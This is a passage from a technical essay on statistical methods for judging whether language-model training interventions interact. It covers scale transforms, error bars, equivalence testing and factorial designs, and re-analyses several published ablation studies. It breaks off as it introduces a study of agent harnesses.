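This works when the noise arises on the latent scale and passes through the same response curve as the effects, but benchmark noise often arises elsewhere. If it comes only from having a limited number of questions, its variance is proportional to p(1−p), and the transform that equalises it is the arcsine of the square root of p. The method would then find a scale with even sampling error, rather than the scale the team wanted, where equal steps represent equal changes in ability. On the arcsine scale, the effects in the eight-cell table don't add, and B appears to reduce A's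 effect by 38%.

*Distributional versus error-filled procedures for transformation* (Birnbaum, 1989) gives a case in which making the effects additive conflicts with making the noise equal. The median responses in a 2×2 table are 1.5, 2, 3 and 4.5, and subtracting 0.75 and taking logarithms makes them exactly additive. On the original scale, however, the interaction contrast is +1 and the responses in all four cells have the same spread around their medians. The data therefore imply an interaction if one assumes equal noise, or unequal noise if one assumes additivity.

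### One curve for many mutations

Geneticists face a much larger version of the same problem. They use the term epistasis for cases where the effect of one mutation depends on another. Under "global epistasis", the effects of mutations add on a hidden trait, such as protein stability, and one curve converts that trait into the measured outcome. The analyst estimates an effect for each mutation and a single curve for all combinations.

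Zachary Sailer and Michael Harms applied this idea in 2017 to seven published data sets, each covering the combinations of a small set of mutations. They wanted to know whether the scale had produced the interactions among three or more mutations that earlier analyses had found in all seven. They fitted an additive model to the raw measurements, plotted the measurements against its predictions, and fitted a power curve to the plot. They then used that curve to straighten the scale and estimated the interactions again.

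Five of the seven data sets had a curved scale, but statistically significant interactions among three or more mutations remained in all seven. These interactions accounted for 2.2% to 31.0% of the variation, with an average of 12.7%. A more flexible curve might have removed more of them, since a power curve can leave a false three-way interaction behind, as the eight-cell example shows.

Other data sets have many more measurements for each effect, so the curve is far less able to absorb real interactions. In 2014 Anders Olson, Nicholas Wu and Ren Sun measured nearly all pairs of changes at 55 positions in a small protein domain. Their design had 1,045 single changes and more than half a million pairs, or about 500 measurements for each effect. In 2018 Jakub Otwinowski, David McCandlish and Joshua Plotkin fitted monotone splines to data from three proteins. The shared curve accounted for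 almost all the measured variation in some of these data, but substantial specific interactions remained in the rest.

No team will train half a million models, but a team may have years of old experiments on the same benchmark. It can estimate one curve from those runs, with a separate effect for each past intervention, and then hold the curve fixed while it analyses A, B and C. The new interventions then don't influence the scale used to measure them. The weakest part of the analogy is the assumption of a single hidden trait, which fails when interventions affect different questions, as in the algebra and geometry example.

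### Testing scores after transforming them

After a program has transformed the scores to make them as additive as it can, an ordinary significance test for interaction is too lenient. The transform uses up an unknown number of degrees of freedom, and the transformed scores are no longer independent, because each depends on a curve fitted to all of them. Anderson, who recognised the problem in 1977, proposed transforming each replication of the experiment separately. The replications are then independent, so the analyst can compute an interaction in each and test whether the average is zero.

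Edward Carterette and Anderson used separate transforms in a 1979 study of loudness and ran a standard analysis of variance on the results. Birnbaum objected in 1982 that their analysis ignored the estimation used to obtain the transformed scores. They had not shown, by proof or simulation, that their test statistic follows its usual distribution after such estimation.

Birnbaum also denied that replication protects against a bad transform. If every replication looks like his table with the hidden reversal, each separate transform will merge the same values, and the average will be perfectly additive. Fitting a different curve to each replication makes the fit more flexible, which is the opposite of what the analyst needs. He proposed instead to state a theory of the noise and fit it along with the effects, but he acknowledged that this only moves the problem, because the same data can support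 additive effects under one theory of the noise and multiplicative effects under another.

Carterette and Anderson replied in 1987. By Birnbaum's account, they said they had themselves criticised fitting a transform to a single replication, and they implied that they had already done what he proposed, which they described as transforming several replications at a time. Birnbaum accepted in 1989 that each of their transforms had covered five repetitions, and he attributed part of the disagreement to different uses of the word "replication". He maintained that his statistical point stood. In their own data, judgments of loudness differences had looked additive under one method of transforming and non-additive under the other.

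Birnbaum's argument is the stronger one for small training experiments. Suppose a team trains all eight cells with three random seeds, and the scores come out in the same order as in the example each time. A free transform fitted to each seed then gives an interaction of exactly zero for all three, however the interventions affect one another. Anderson himself wrote that finding no significant departure from additivity after a transform may have little bearing on whether the process is additive, and he recommended more levels, more factors and more than one replication per transform.

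### Refitting and predicting

One remedy is to bootstrap the whole analysis, which means repeatedly resampling the runs and test questions, estimating the curve again, and computing the interaction on the new scale. The spread of the results then includes uncertainty about the scale. Estimating λ once and keeping it fixed omits this uncertainty and makes the interval too narrow.

Refitting the transform in each bootstrap sample doesn't help if the transform is too flexible. With an unrestricted monotone curve and a 2×2 table, every bootstrap sample without a reversal gives an interaction of exactly zero. If reversals are rare, the 95% interval will run from zero to zero.

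Predicting a combination left out of the fit is a harder test. Anderson suggested a similar test for experiments with three factors, in which one chooses the transform that makes A and B additive and then tests whether C adds to them on that scale. A team can go further by fitting the curve and the effects to all cells but one, predicting the missing score, and converting the prediction back to percentage points. The table shows the results when we leave out the example's cell with all three interventions and fit each scale to the other seven.

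| Scale | Predicted score with all three |
|---|---|
| Percentage points | 109.3% |
| Best power of the success rate | 100.5% |
| Best power of the failure rate | 97.9% |
| Any increasing curve | anything above 94.8% |
| Logit | 97.6% |

The actual score is 97.6%. The logit scale predicts it exactly because we used that scale to build the table. Percentage points and powers of the success rate both predict impossible scores, although the powers looked excellent when judged by correlation. The free curve fitted all eight cells perfectly, but it predicts only that three interventions together will score higher than A and B together.

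The joint cell is a demanding test because it lies beyond the other cells on the latent scale, so predicting its score requires extrapolating the curve. Holding out the combination of A and C would be an easier test because its score is in the middle of the range. Teams also often train the joint cell last, so they can record the prediction before the run starts. If a team then uses the result to choose between scales, it needs another unseen combination to test the chosen scale.

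## Error bars, test items and the choice of runs

A standard error measures how much a score would vary if the team repeated the measurement, for example with new test items. It does not measure whether the scale is right, so a large experiment on a curved scale gives a very precise estimate of an apparent interaction that the curve produced.

For a score p on n independent right-or-wrong items, the standard errors are

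SE(p) = √(p(1−p)/n)
SE(logit p) = 1/√(n·p(1−p))

The first is largest at 50%, where the second is smallest. If the four cells are independent, the squared standard error of the contrast is the sum of their squared standard errors. The table applies this to the easier test from the first section, with 500 separate items per cell.

| Cell | Score | SE in points | Logits | SE in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
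| Neither | 70.0% | 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| A only | 91.3% | 1.3 | 2.35 | 0.16 |
| B only | 91.3% | 1.3 | 2.35 | 0.16 |
| Both | 97.9% | 0.6 | 3.85 | 0.31 |
| Interaction contrast | −14.6 points | 2.8 | 0 | 0.40 |

In percentage points the contrast is more than five standard errors from zero, which looks decisive, although A and B are independent by construction. In logits the contrast is zero, but the estimate is imprecise. Most of the uncertainty comes from the model with both interventions, which gets only about 10 of its 500 items wrong. (With no wrong answers at all, the formula fails.)

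### More items, more false findings

A larger test makes the false finding more likely. If the team tests for an interaction in percentage points at the usual 5% level, its approximate chance of a significant result is:

| Items per cell | Chance of a significant interaction |
|---|---|
| 50 | 38% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 200 | 91% |
| 500 | over 99.9% |

In *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) used simulated data to examine how an outcome's distribution and scale affect estimates of interactions. Ordinary linear models produced severe bias and many false interactions when the outcome was a yes-or-no answer or a count. Cutting off a normally distributed outcome at a limit, or stretching its scale unevenly, also created false interactions.

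For small interventions, noise is usually a bigger problem than the scale. The two 0.2-logit interventions in the second section produced an artefact of −0.37 points. With 500 items per cell, the standard error of the interaction estimate is 3.4 points, so the false-alarm rate stays close to 5%. Even with 100,000 items per cell, the false-alarm rate would reach only about a third. A team comparing two modest changes to a training recipe should probably first check whether it can detect any interaction.

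### Items, answers and training runs

Chance affects a benchmark score in at least three ways. The test contains only a sample of the items it could have contained. The model may answer the same item differently on another attempt. Repeating the same training recipe with a different random seed, which changes things like the starting weights and data order, also produces a somewhat different model.

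Miller (2024) gives formulas for the first two in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In his example, the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Taking two answers per item instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, and taking four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of items.

Repeated answers to one item, or several questions about the same passage, don't count as independent items. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was three times as large once he allowed for questions sharing a passage. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, handles the problem by resampling whole groups. Many published error bars are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in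 Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

**Using the same items in every cell** usually makes the contrast more precise, because models tend to find the same items hard. The team computes

dᵢ = y₁₁,ᵢ − y₁₀,ᵢ − y₀₁,ᵢ + y₀₀,ᵢ

for each item i, and divides the standard deviation of these values by √n. If the four cells have equal variances and every pair of cells has correlation r across items, sharing items multiplies the variance of the contrast by 1 − r. (Miller says that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance of a difference by a third, but his own formula gives a half.) For grouped items, the team adds up the deviations of dᵢ from their mean within each passage before squaring them.

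Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the effect of pairing and repeated answers across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of a single model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. For two models near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8 points with it. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

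These gains apply to a comparison of particular trained models. A claim that B weakens A's effect is about what happens when someone trains with A and B, so the unit of replication is the training run. The same random variation in training affects all the answers from one run. Suppose scores from repeated runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of one point. With one run per cell, the contrast has a standard error of at least two points, even with a million items. Four runs per cell would reduce the run-to-run part of that error to one point.

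Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed. If item noise and answer noise explained all the differences, about 5% of the pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. More pairs did on the Natural Questions benchmark, and fewer did on HellaSwag. Wang argues that variation between seeds shouldn't replace the usual standard of significance, since it doesn't show what would happen with other questions. That is right for ranking two finished models, but a claim about training has to allow for variation between seeds as well as between questions.

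Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommend explicit statistical models that estimate item difficulty and divide the variance among its sources. For a training experiment, the team can extend the item-level formula from the third section:

logit(Pⱼᵣ) = θ − δⱼ + αA + βB + γAB + uᵣ

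The new term uᵣ is the effect of chance on run r. With one run per cell, the data cannot separate the interaction γ from the chance effects of the four runs. With three runs per cell, the team can estimate the variation between runs with eight degrees of freedom, and a 95% interval based on that variation extends 2.31 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects mixed models to Miller's formulas. A mixed model assumes a single variance for all groups of items, while Miller's formula estimates the dependence directly from the data. Comparing the two is a useful check when the questions on some passages are much more repetitive than those on others.

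### Showing that an interaction is small

In the 500-item example, the logit contrast is far from significant, but its 95% interval runs from −0.78 to +0.78. A alone adds 1.5 logits, so the data can't rule out that B removes half of A's effect.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that an interaction is too small to matter. Before seeing the results, the team chooses a margin, the largest interaction that wouldn't matter for its decision. It then runs two one-sided tests, one of whether the interaction is at or below the negative margin and the other of whether it is at or above the positive margin. If the team rejects both at the 5% level, it can conclude that the interaction lies between the margins. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between them. Donald Schuirmann described the procedure in 1987 for showing that two versions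 of a drug reach the bloodstream in similar amounts.

If the margin is 0.5 logits, a third of A's effect, the team in the example can't claim equivalence. Its estimate is exactly zero, but the 90% interval runs from −0.65 to +0.65. To have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when there is no interaction, the team would need about 2,700 independent items per cell. Even that may not be enough if results differ between runs of the same recipe. If runs vary by 0.1 logits and the team trains one per cell, the chance can't exceed about 61%, however many items it uses.

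A result can also be both significantly different from zero and equivalent to zero within the chosen margin. A contrast of −0.10 logits with a standard error of 0.04 is significant, but its interval is well inside the margin, so the interaction is probably real and too small to matter. Equivalence on one scale doesn't imply equivalence on another, as the first section's scores of 70, 80, 80 and 90% show.

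*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* combines equivalence bounds fixed in advance with a null test that compares two samples from the same model. A team could run a similar check by treating a change of seed as a sham version of B. The contrast should then be zero apart from noise, so frequent significant results would mean the error bars are too narrow. The check can't detect a curved scale, however, because the sham doesn't move the model along that scale.

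### Choosing items and outcomes

The easiest way to deal with a ceiling is to find it before the main runs. A pilot with the untreated model and each single intervention shows roughly where the joint score will fall. If A and B each add about 1.5 logits, a test on which the untreated model scores 18% is a good choice. With additive effects, the model would score 50% with either intervention and 82% with both. The contrast in points would then be zero, so the choice between points and logits would hardly matter. With 500 items per cell, the standard error in logits would fall from 0.40 to 0.21, and the equivalence test above would need about 730 items per cell instead of 2,700.

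Selecting items by the untreated model's mistakes can create a false interaction. Suppose interventions A and B do nothing, and every model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly. If the team keeps only the items that the untreated model got wrong and reuses those answers, the untreated model scores 0% and the other three models score about 50%. The interaction contrast is then about −50 points. Collecting new answers solves the problem in this example, but not when the untreated training run happened to produce a model that is weak on those items. Choosing items with models outside the experiment is safer.

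Hard tests are often small. Wang notes that many leading tests of AI agents have fewer than 1,000 tasks and some have fewer than 100. With 89 tasks and scores near 50%, an unpaired contrast has a standard error of more than 10 points. A pass or fail on most test tasks gives very little information for the computing time it takes, though he accepts that a single success on a famous open problem would be impressive.

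**Continuous outcomes** give more information per item. In Miller's example, where the chances of a correct answer are evenly spread across items, recording the probability of the correct option removes two thirds of the variance, but this works only if the model answers without writing out its reasoning. These probabilities still lie between 0 and 1, so averaging them reduces noise without making the response curve linear. Prediction loss avoids the 100% ceiling, but equal reductions in loss may not reflect equal gains in ability, and loss has a floor because some text is unpredictable.

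Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are) just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, lowering it turns success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100% into rates of exactly 0 or 100%. This triples the variance between items, which repeated sampling cannot reduce. In another example, lowering the temperature raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. A team that changes the temperature between cells would therefore also change the response curve.

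If the budget allows, a second base model or a second test with scores on the other side of 50% is a good way to detect an artefact. The two tests in the first section would both show a highly significant interaction, but with opposite signs (the standard error on the harder test is 3.5 points). Testing several doses of each intervention also helps to estimate the curve.

The team should also fix the scale before the main runs, or else allow for the uncertainty of a fitted transform in its interval.

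### Which combinations to train

Statisticians disagree about why to run a factorial design. Walwyn and colleagues describe one tradition, common in British clinical trials, that uses it to answer two questions with one sample. For example, researchers used one trial of 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks to test both a clot-dissolving drug and aspirin. Every patient contributed to the estimate for both drugs, but the researchers had to assume that the drugs didn't interact. The older tradition, going back to Fisher, uses factorial designs whether or not interactions are likely.

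A design large enough to detect the main effects is usually too small to detect the interaction. If each cell's score has a standard error of s, the standard error is s for A's main effect, 1.4s for A's effect without B, and 2s for the interaction, measured as the difference between A's effects with and without B. Suppose B halves A's effect. A's main effect is then three quarters of its effect without B, while the interaction is half of that effect and has twice the main effect's standard error. The team would need nine times as many runs to detect the interaction as reliably as the main effect.

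A full factorial with k interventions has 2ᵏ cells, so five interventions need 32 training runs before any replication. A fractional factorial needs fewer runs because it uses only a chosen subset of the cells, but this causes aliasing, which means that the design can't distinguish certain effects from each other.

The eight-cell example from the previous section shows how this works. Suppose the team trains only four of the models, with A alone (80.2%), B alone (87.0%), C alone (76.9%) and all three (97.6%). Its estimate of A's main effect is

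½(80.2 + 97.6 − 87.0 − 76.9) = 7.0 points

The full design gives 11.3 points. The estimate is too low because it adds half of the −8.6-point interaction contrast between B and C to A's main effect. The other four cells would give 15.6 points, because their estimate subtracts that half. In logits, either set of four cells gives exactly 1.0, the true value, because there are no interactions on that scale. The choice of scale therefore matters in a fractional design even for someone who only wants main effects.

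In larger designs, a team can choose which effects to confuse. With five interventions, 16 well-chosen cells of the 32 alias each main effect with a four-way interaction and each two-way interaction with a three-way one. Walwyn and colleagues describe a similar experiment on six changes to the feedback that hospitals receive, which used 32 of the 64 combinations to screen out ineffective changes. Running a fraction of the cells is sensible for screening, but a team that wants to establish that two particular interventions interact should train all four of their cells, with replication.

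Five interventions also produce ten pairs. If none of them interact and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 40%. *evalci* corrects for this when comparing models, and counts every comparison made, not just those reported. Tests for interactions should follow the same rule.

### Judging correct answers against each other

When harder items aren't available, correct answers may still contain information about ability. Researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups tested several ways of extracting it in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026).

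The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. They counted an item as saturated if the three strongest models from the preceding half-year all solved it. They used the other items to measure each new model's ability with item response theory. A language model then compared pairs of correct solutions to saturated items, in both orders, and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers used comparisons among the older models, whose abilities they knew, to work out how the log odds of winning relate to differences in ability. They then estimated the new models' abilities from their results against the older ones.

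For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, a 5.3-fold reduction from the 1.37 of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. When a judge scored one solution at a time, the error was 1.01. The baseline is weak because new models are usually better than the previous average, and some of the improvement may come from recognising general progress. The advantage was statistically clear in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

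The method failed badly on new kinds of models. In mathematics, judges underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025 by two to three units of ability, and the squared error was 6.20, against 0.24 for other models from the same period. Stricter definitions of saturation also weakened the result. When every old and new model had to solve an item before it counted as saturated, the error rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's, and in science it was higher than the baseline's. Judging cost $55 to $105 for each set of new models. Adding items didn't always help, because judges repeated the same biases.

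The study compared released models, so it doesn't show whether pairwise judging can measure an interaction between training interventions. An error of 0.26 corresponds to about half a unit per model. If the errors of four cells were independent, their contrast would typically be off by about one unit, which is larger than the study's coding gap between the best open models of late 2025 and early 2026. Cells trained from the same base model may share some errors, which would cancel, but an intervention that changes a model's style could add new ones. In one example, the judge preferred a physics answer in both presentation orders because its derivation was fuller, and missed a mistake in that derivation. A team using this method should first test it on an intervention that makes answers longer without making the model more capable.

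### Reporting checklist

A report of an interaction between training interventions should give:

- the decision or claim at stake, the scale chosen for it, and whether the team chose that scale before seeing the results
- the score of every cell, with the test's floor and ceiling if they aren't 0 and 100%
- the contrast in raw units and on the chosen scale, with an interval for each, and whether a monotone transform could remove it
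- the numbers of training runs per cell, items, and answers per item, and which of these sources of noise the intervals cover
- how the team selected the items, and whether the cells share items or seeds
- the equivalence margin, for any claim that there is no important interaction
- every interaction tested, including those that showed nothing
- the aliased effects, if the team trained only a fraction of the combinations

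## Whether published capability gains add up

Few published studies report everything on that checklist, but several report enough cells for us to re-examine their conclusions. For each, we can ask which combinations the researchers trained, on what scale they judged additivity, whether any change helps in one setting and hurts in another, and how a different scale would affect the conclusion.

### Gains measured in compute

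Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a change reduces the training computation needed to reach the same quality. If a model with the change needs a third of the computation to reach a given loss, the gain is 3×. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function f(C), where training with computation C under the old method gives the same loss as training with C/f(C) under the new one.

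This measure avoids the problem of ceilings, because two models with equal losses still have equal losses after any monotone transform of the loss. But it also has a scale. Researchers usually multiply gains, so 2× and 3× make 6×, which assumes that effects add in the logarithm of compute.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption on a Transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with 3.6 million parameters. They put back one older component at a time and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. The model needed 1.17× as much computation with an older activation function, 1.44× with an older way of encoding word positions, 1.87× with normalisation after each layer instead of before it, and 1.09× with the older type of normalisation. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

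They then reverted all of these changes together. The separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but the measured combined gain was 1.33×. With an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers largely replaced, as the starting point, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, and the measured combined gain was 7.9×.

The LSTM comparison adds no independent evidence of a shortfall. Both of its totals include the same step of about 6× from the LSTM to the older Transformer, so they differ only because 3.55 differs from 1.33.

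### Do the improvements overlap?

Gundlach and colleagues call the gains "sub-multiplicative", which sounds as if the improvements provide some of the same benefit. But they measured each gain by removing a component from the finished model, and in that design overlap has the opposite effect. Suppose A and B together halve the compute needed to reach some loss, from 2 units to 1:

| | A only | B only | Product of gains when removing each from the full model | Product of gains when adding each to the old model |
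|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either change is enough by itself | 1 | 1 | 1× | 4× |
| Neither change works without the other | 2 | 2 | 4× | 1× |

The combined gain is 2× in both rows. If the changes overlap completely, removing one doesn't reduce the gain, so the product is too small. If they depend on each other, removing either one eliminates the whole gain, so the product includes that gain twice.

If the score is log efficiency, the interaction contrast for two changes equals the log of the product of the individual gains minus the log of the combined gain. The contrast is therefore positive when the product exceeds the combined gain. With more than two changes, the excess is a sum of interactions that counts the higher-order ones more than once, so a positive excess means that dependence outweighs overlap in that sum. The shortfall from 3.55× to 1.33× is therefore evidence that the components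 work better together. A team that had added them one at a time to the old Transformer might well have reported a combined gain larger than the product of the individual gains.

Gundlach and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this reading. A Ford Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the rest of the modern car doesn't suit it. Replacing every part with its old counterpart avoids that mismatch.

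The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while the gains for single components come from individual training runs. In a footnote, the paper gives the combined gain from individual runs as 2.7×, which is fairer to compare with the predicted 3.55×. On the same basis, the LSTM comparison would be roughly 7.8× predicted against 5.9× measured.

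For the 2.7× figure, the conclusion depends on the scale. Adding up the extra compute that each older component requires (17%, 44%, 87%, 9% and a few per cent for the schedule) predicts that the older Transformer needs about 2.6 times as much compute as the modern one, close to the measured 2.7. The effects are therefore almost exactly additive in compute, but together they are smaller than multiplying them would predict.

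With the 1.33× figure, no rescaling would remove the interaction. Moving the normalisation alone multiplies the computation needed by 1.87, so a model with that one old component needs more computation than a model with all of them. Each of the other old components would have to increase the computation needed in the modern model, but together they would have to reduce it once the normalisation has moved. The evidence for an interaction that rescaling can't remove is therefore weak, because it depends on comparing a fitted curve with individual runs.

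**The loss threshold** matters most for the LSTM. At a loss of 5.3 the Transformer's advantage is 7.9×, but at 4.4 it is 29×, and Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77× for the compute budgets of 2017. They fit the curve

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

to each architecture, where L is the loss and 1.9 is their estimate of the part that no model can remove. The exponent α is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Solving for C shows that the Transformer's advantage grows as the removable loss falls, roughly as the removable loss to the power −4.2. Between the two thresholds, that loss falls from 3.4 to 2.5, which multiplies the advantage by 3.6.

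Architecture and compute therefore interact, so a figure for the gain from Transformers is incomplete without the loss or compute budget at which it applies. The choice of baseline can also determine whether there seems to be progress. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers (described below), the gain relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year by the paper's calculations, while the gain relative to ordinary Transformers trained with the same compute stays at 2×.

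Tuning may also produce interactions. The researchers retuned the learning rate for each version but kept most other settings fixed, and a component may look bad because those settings suit its replacement. They report finding it nearly impossible to scale Transformers trained with plain gradient descent at batch sizes above 128. They measured a gap of only 1.67× between plain gradient descent and the usual AdamW when they used a batch size of 64 and settings from another study.

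### Five changes in sixteen combinations

Sengupta judged whether the gains from five changes add up directly in nats of validation loss. The first change is mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks. The others are the Muon optimiser, extra normalisation, the attention gate described in the first section, and a hybrid that replaces six of the eight attention layers with a recurrent memory.

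All models had about 51 million active parameters and trained on 300 million tokens. Sengupta ran the 16 combinations with an odd number of changes on, each with two seeds. On average, the experts lowered the loss by 0.098 nats, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and the extra normalisation by 0.019, while the gate made almost no difference. The experts' gain is partly due to size, because models with experts have about three times as many total parameters.

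Results from repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats. After an adjustment for 15 comparisons, an average effect needs to exceed about 0.0043 to stand out from noise. With only one seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects themselves, assuming that most of them were zero. Many of the effects were real, so the estimated standard deviation was about 0.020, nearly six times too large.

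Six of the ten pairwise contrasts exceed the margin. The table shows the largest four, converted to the undivided contrast used in earlier sections. As with failure rates, a positive contrast means that two interventions together gain less than the sum of their separate gains.

| Pair | Effect of the first change without the second | With the second | Contrast | Three-way interaction that the design can't separate from it |
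|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, hybrid | −0.0628 | −0.0384 | +0.0244 | gate, normalisation, experts |
| Gate, Muon | −0.0098 | +0.0134 | +0.0232 | normalisation, experts, hybrid |
| Normalisation, experts | −0.0083 | −0.0305 | −0.0222 | gate, Muon, hybrid |
| Muon, experts | −0.0414 | −0.0598 | −0.0184 | gate, normalisation, hybrid |

A curved loss scale is unlikely to explain these contrasts. As in Tukey's test, a single smooth curve should give each pair a contrast roughly proportional to the product of its main effects. Muon with the hybrid and normalisation with the experts have almost the same product, but their contrasts are about equal in size and opposite in sign. The effects are also small compared with the loss of about 3.8 nats. If Muon and the hybrid each removed a fixed proportion of the loss above 1.9 nats, the contrast would be about +0.001, far below the measured +0.024.

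The gate seems to help without Muon and hurt with it, but this pattern could instead come from a three-way interaction between normalisation, experts and the hybrid. Every model has an odd number of changes, so the study contains no complete 2×2 table in which the other three changes stay fixed, and its design cannot separate the two explanations.

We can check whether such higher-order interactions are negligible against the untreated baseline, which lies outside the 16 combinations. Based only on the main effects and pairwise contrasts, the gate alone should raise the baseline's loss by about 0.001 nats. In the one seed for which Sengupta reports the comparison, it lowered the loss by 0.019 nats. The discrepancy is nearly four standard errors if run-to-run errors are independent. Either that baseline run was unusually poor or some higher-order interactions are large, in which case the contrasts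 in the table may not be due to the pairs they are attributed to.

The study already has the baseline, the gate alone and Muon alone, so adding a model with just the gate and Muon would complete a 2×2 table. A second seed for the baseline would show whether the first was unlucky.

Sengupta concludes that the main gains mostly combine, partly because the largest pairwise contrast plus its margin is 0.017 nats, below a practical limit of 0.02. That calculation uses the halved contrast. For a team deciding whether to add the hybrid to a model that already uses Muon, the relevant figure is the full change in benefit, which is 0.024 nats, with an upper limit of 0.033. The conclusion is still reasonable for the experts, whose gain is four times as large as any pairwise interaction, but not for the hybrid, which loses half its benefit in models with Muon.

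### Training on the same text many times

*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of a reversal. The researchers trained a 150-million-parameter model repeatedly on 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the usual amount for a model of that size. With ordinary training, the loss on new text was lowest after 16 passes and then rose as the model memorised the data.

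They tried to delay this by altering the training examples. One method replaces 15% of the input tokens with random ones, another presents half of the sequences from right to left, and a third sometimes trains the model to predict a token further ahead than the next one (offset prediction). They always tested with ordinary next-token prediction on unaltered text. Their tables give results for all eight combinations of these three methods, although the paper doesn't present them as a factorial experiment.

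| Methods | Lowest loss at a constant learning rate | Lowest loss after reducing the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 4.000 |
| Replacement | 3.841 | 3.826 |
| Right-to-left | 3.910 | 3.912 |
| Offset | 3.870 | 3.870 |
| Replacement and right-to-left | 3.887 | 3.884 |
| Replacement and offset | 3.995 | 3.909 |
| Right-to-left and offset | 3.841 | 3.824 |
| All three | 3.879 | not run |

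Random replacement lowers the loss by 0.174 when used alone, but raises it by 0.125 when added to offset prediction. Offset prediction likewise helps alone and hurts when added to replacement. A monotone transform can't remove either reversal. Chen and colleagues plausibly suggest that the two interventions interfere because random replacement corrupts the nearby context that predicting a more distant token depends on.

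Part of the harm came from stopping the comparison before the usual final reduction in learning rate. After that reduction, adding replacement to offset prediction still raises the loss, but by 0.039 instead of 0.125. The effect of right-to-left training also reverses, lowering the baseline's loss by 0.088 but raising the loss by 0.058 when added to replacement.

The tables give one loss per configuration and don't report variation between seeds. In Sengupta's experiment, the difference between two single runs had a standard error of about 0.005 nats. If that held here, all these reversals would be clearly larger than the noise. But training for dozens of passes may be noisier, and some of the combined runs had spikes in their loss. The four cells for replacement and offset prediction are worth repeating with more seeds.

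The amount of replacement also affects how well the methods combine. Used alone, 15% replacement gives a lower loss than 5% (3.841 against 3.912). Combined with both other methods, 5% gives the lower loss (3.805 against 3.879) and the best result in the study. A team that tuned each method separately before combining them would have chosen 15% and ended up with a higher loss.

Chen and colleagues call right-to-left training and offset prediction synergistic because the two together do better than either alone. In nats, however, their gains are less than additive. After the learning-rate reduction, the separate improvements in loss are 0.088 and 0.130, which add up to 0.218, but the combined improvement is only 0.176.

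Unlike the reversals, this shortfall is removable. If the limited data kept the model's loss from falling below about 3.73, the excess over that floor would be 0.272 with neither method, 0.184 and 0.142 with one, and 0.096 with both. Each method would then remove the same proportion of the excess with or without the other. We chose this hypothetical floor to make the effects multiply, but it is consistent with all the losses in the study.

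Benchmark accuracy would suggest yet another conclusion, that the two methods together are worse than either alone. Averaged over five tests, accuracy is 42.5% with right-to-left training, 43.3% with offset prediction and 42.1% with both. But guessing would score about 40% on these tests and the untreated model scores 41.0%, so all of the models are close to chance. Scores on a single test also range from 50% to 60% across the models. Chen and colleagues sensibly treat accuracy only as supporting evidence.

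### When the benchmark misses the interference

An earlier study of changes to finished models found a similar weakness in a widely used benchmark. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) applied pairs of methods one after the other, mainly to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Some methods edited facts, some made the model forget hazardous knowledge, and others compressed the model. The study covered 417 combinations.

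They measured how good the result was in the better order and how much it changed when they swapped the order. Neither measure compares the joint effect with the separate effects, so neither is an interaction contrast. A difference between the two orders is still informative, because it persists under any strictly increasing change of scale.

One pair was MEMIT, which edits facts, and Wanda, which here set a quarter of the model's weights to zero. The edits succeeded 95% of the time in the better order and about 71% in the other. The model scored 59% on MMLU, the general exam, in both orders. This is unsurprising, because each batch changed only 50 facts. If an intervention barely changes an exam score, that score can't show whether another intervention undoes the first.

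Some larger problems did show up in MMLU scores. When one unlearning method was combined with fine-tuned edits, swapping the order changed edit success by 67 points and MMLU by 18. Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks are a poor substitute for measuring what each intervention was meant to achieve.

### When the scoring rule creates the reversal

Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, studied additions to AI agents that don't change the model's weights. They combined four models with written instructions called skills and with four levels of harness, the software that runs the agent. The study recorded nearly 900,000 attempts, so sampling noise is a smaller concern than in the training studies.

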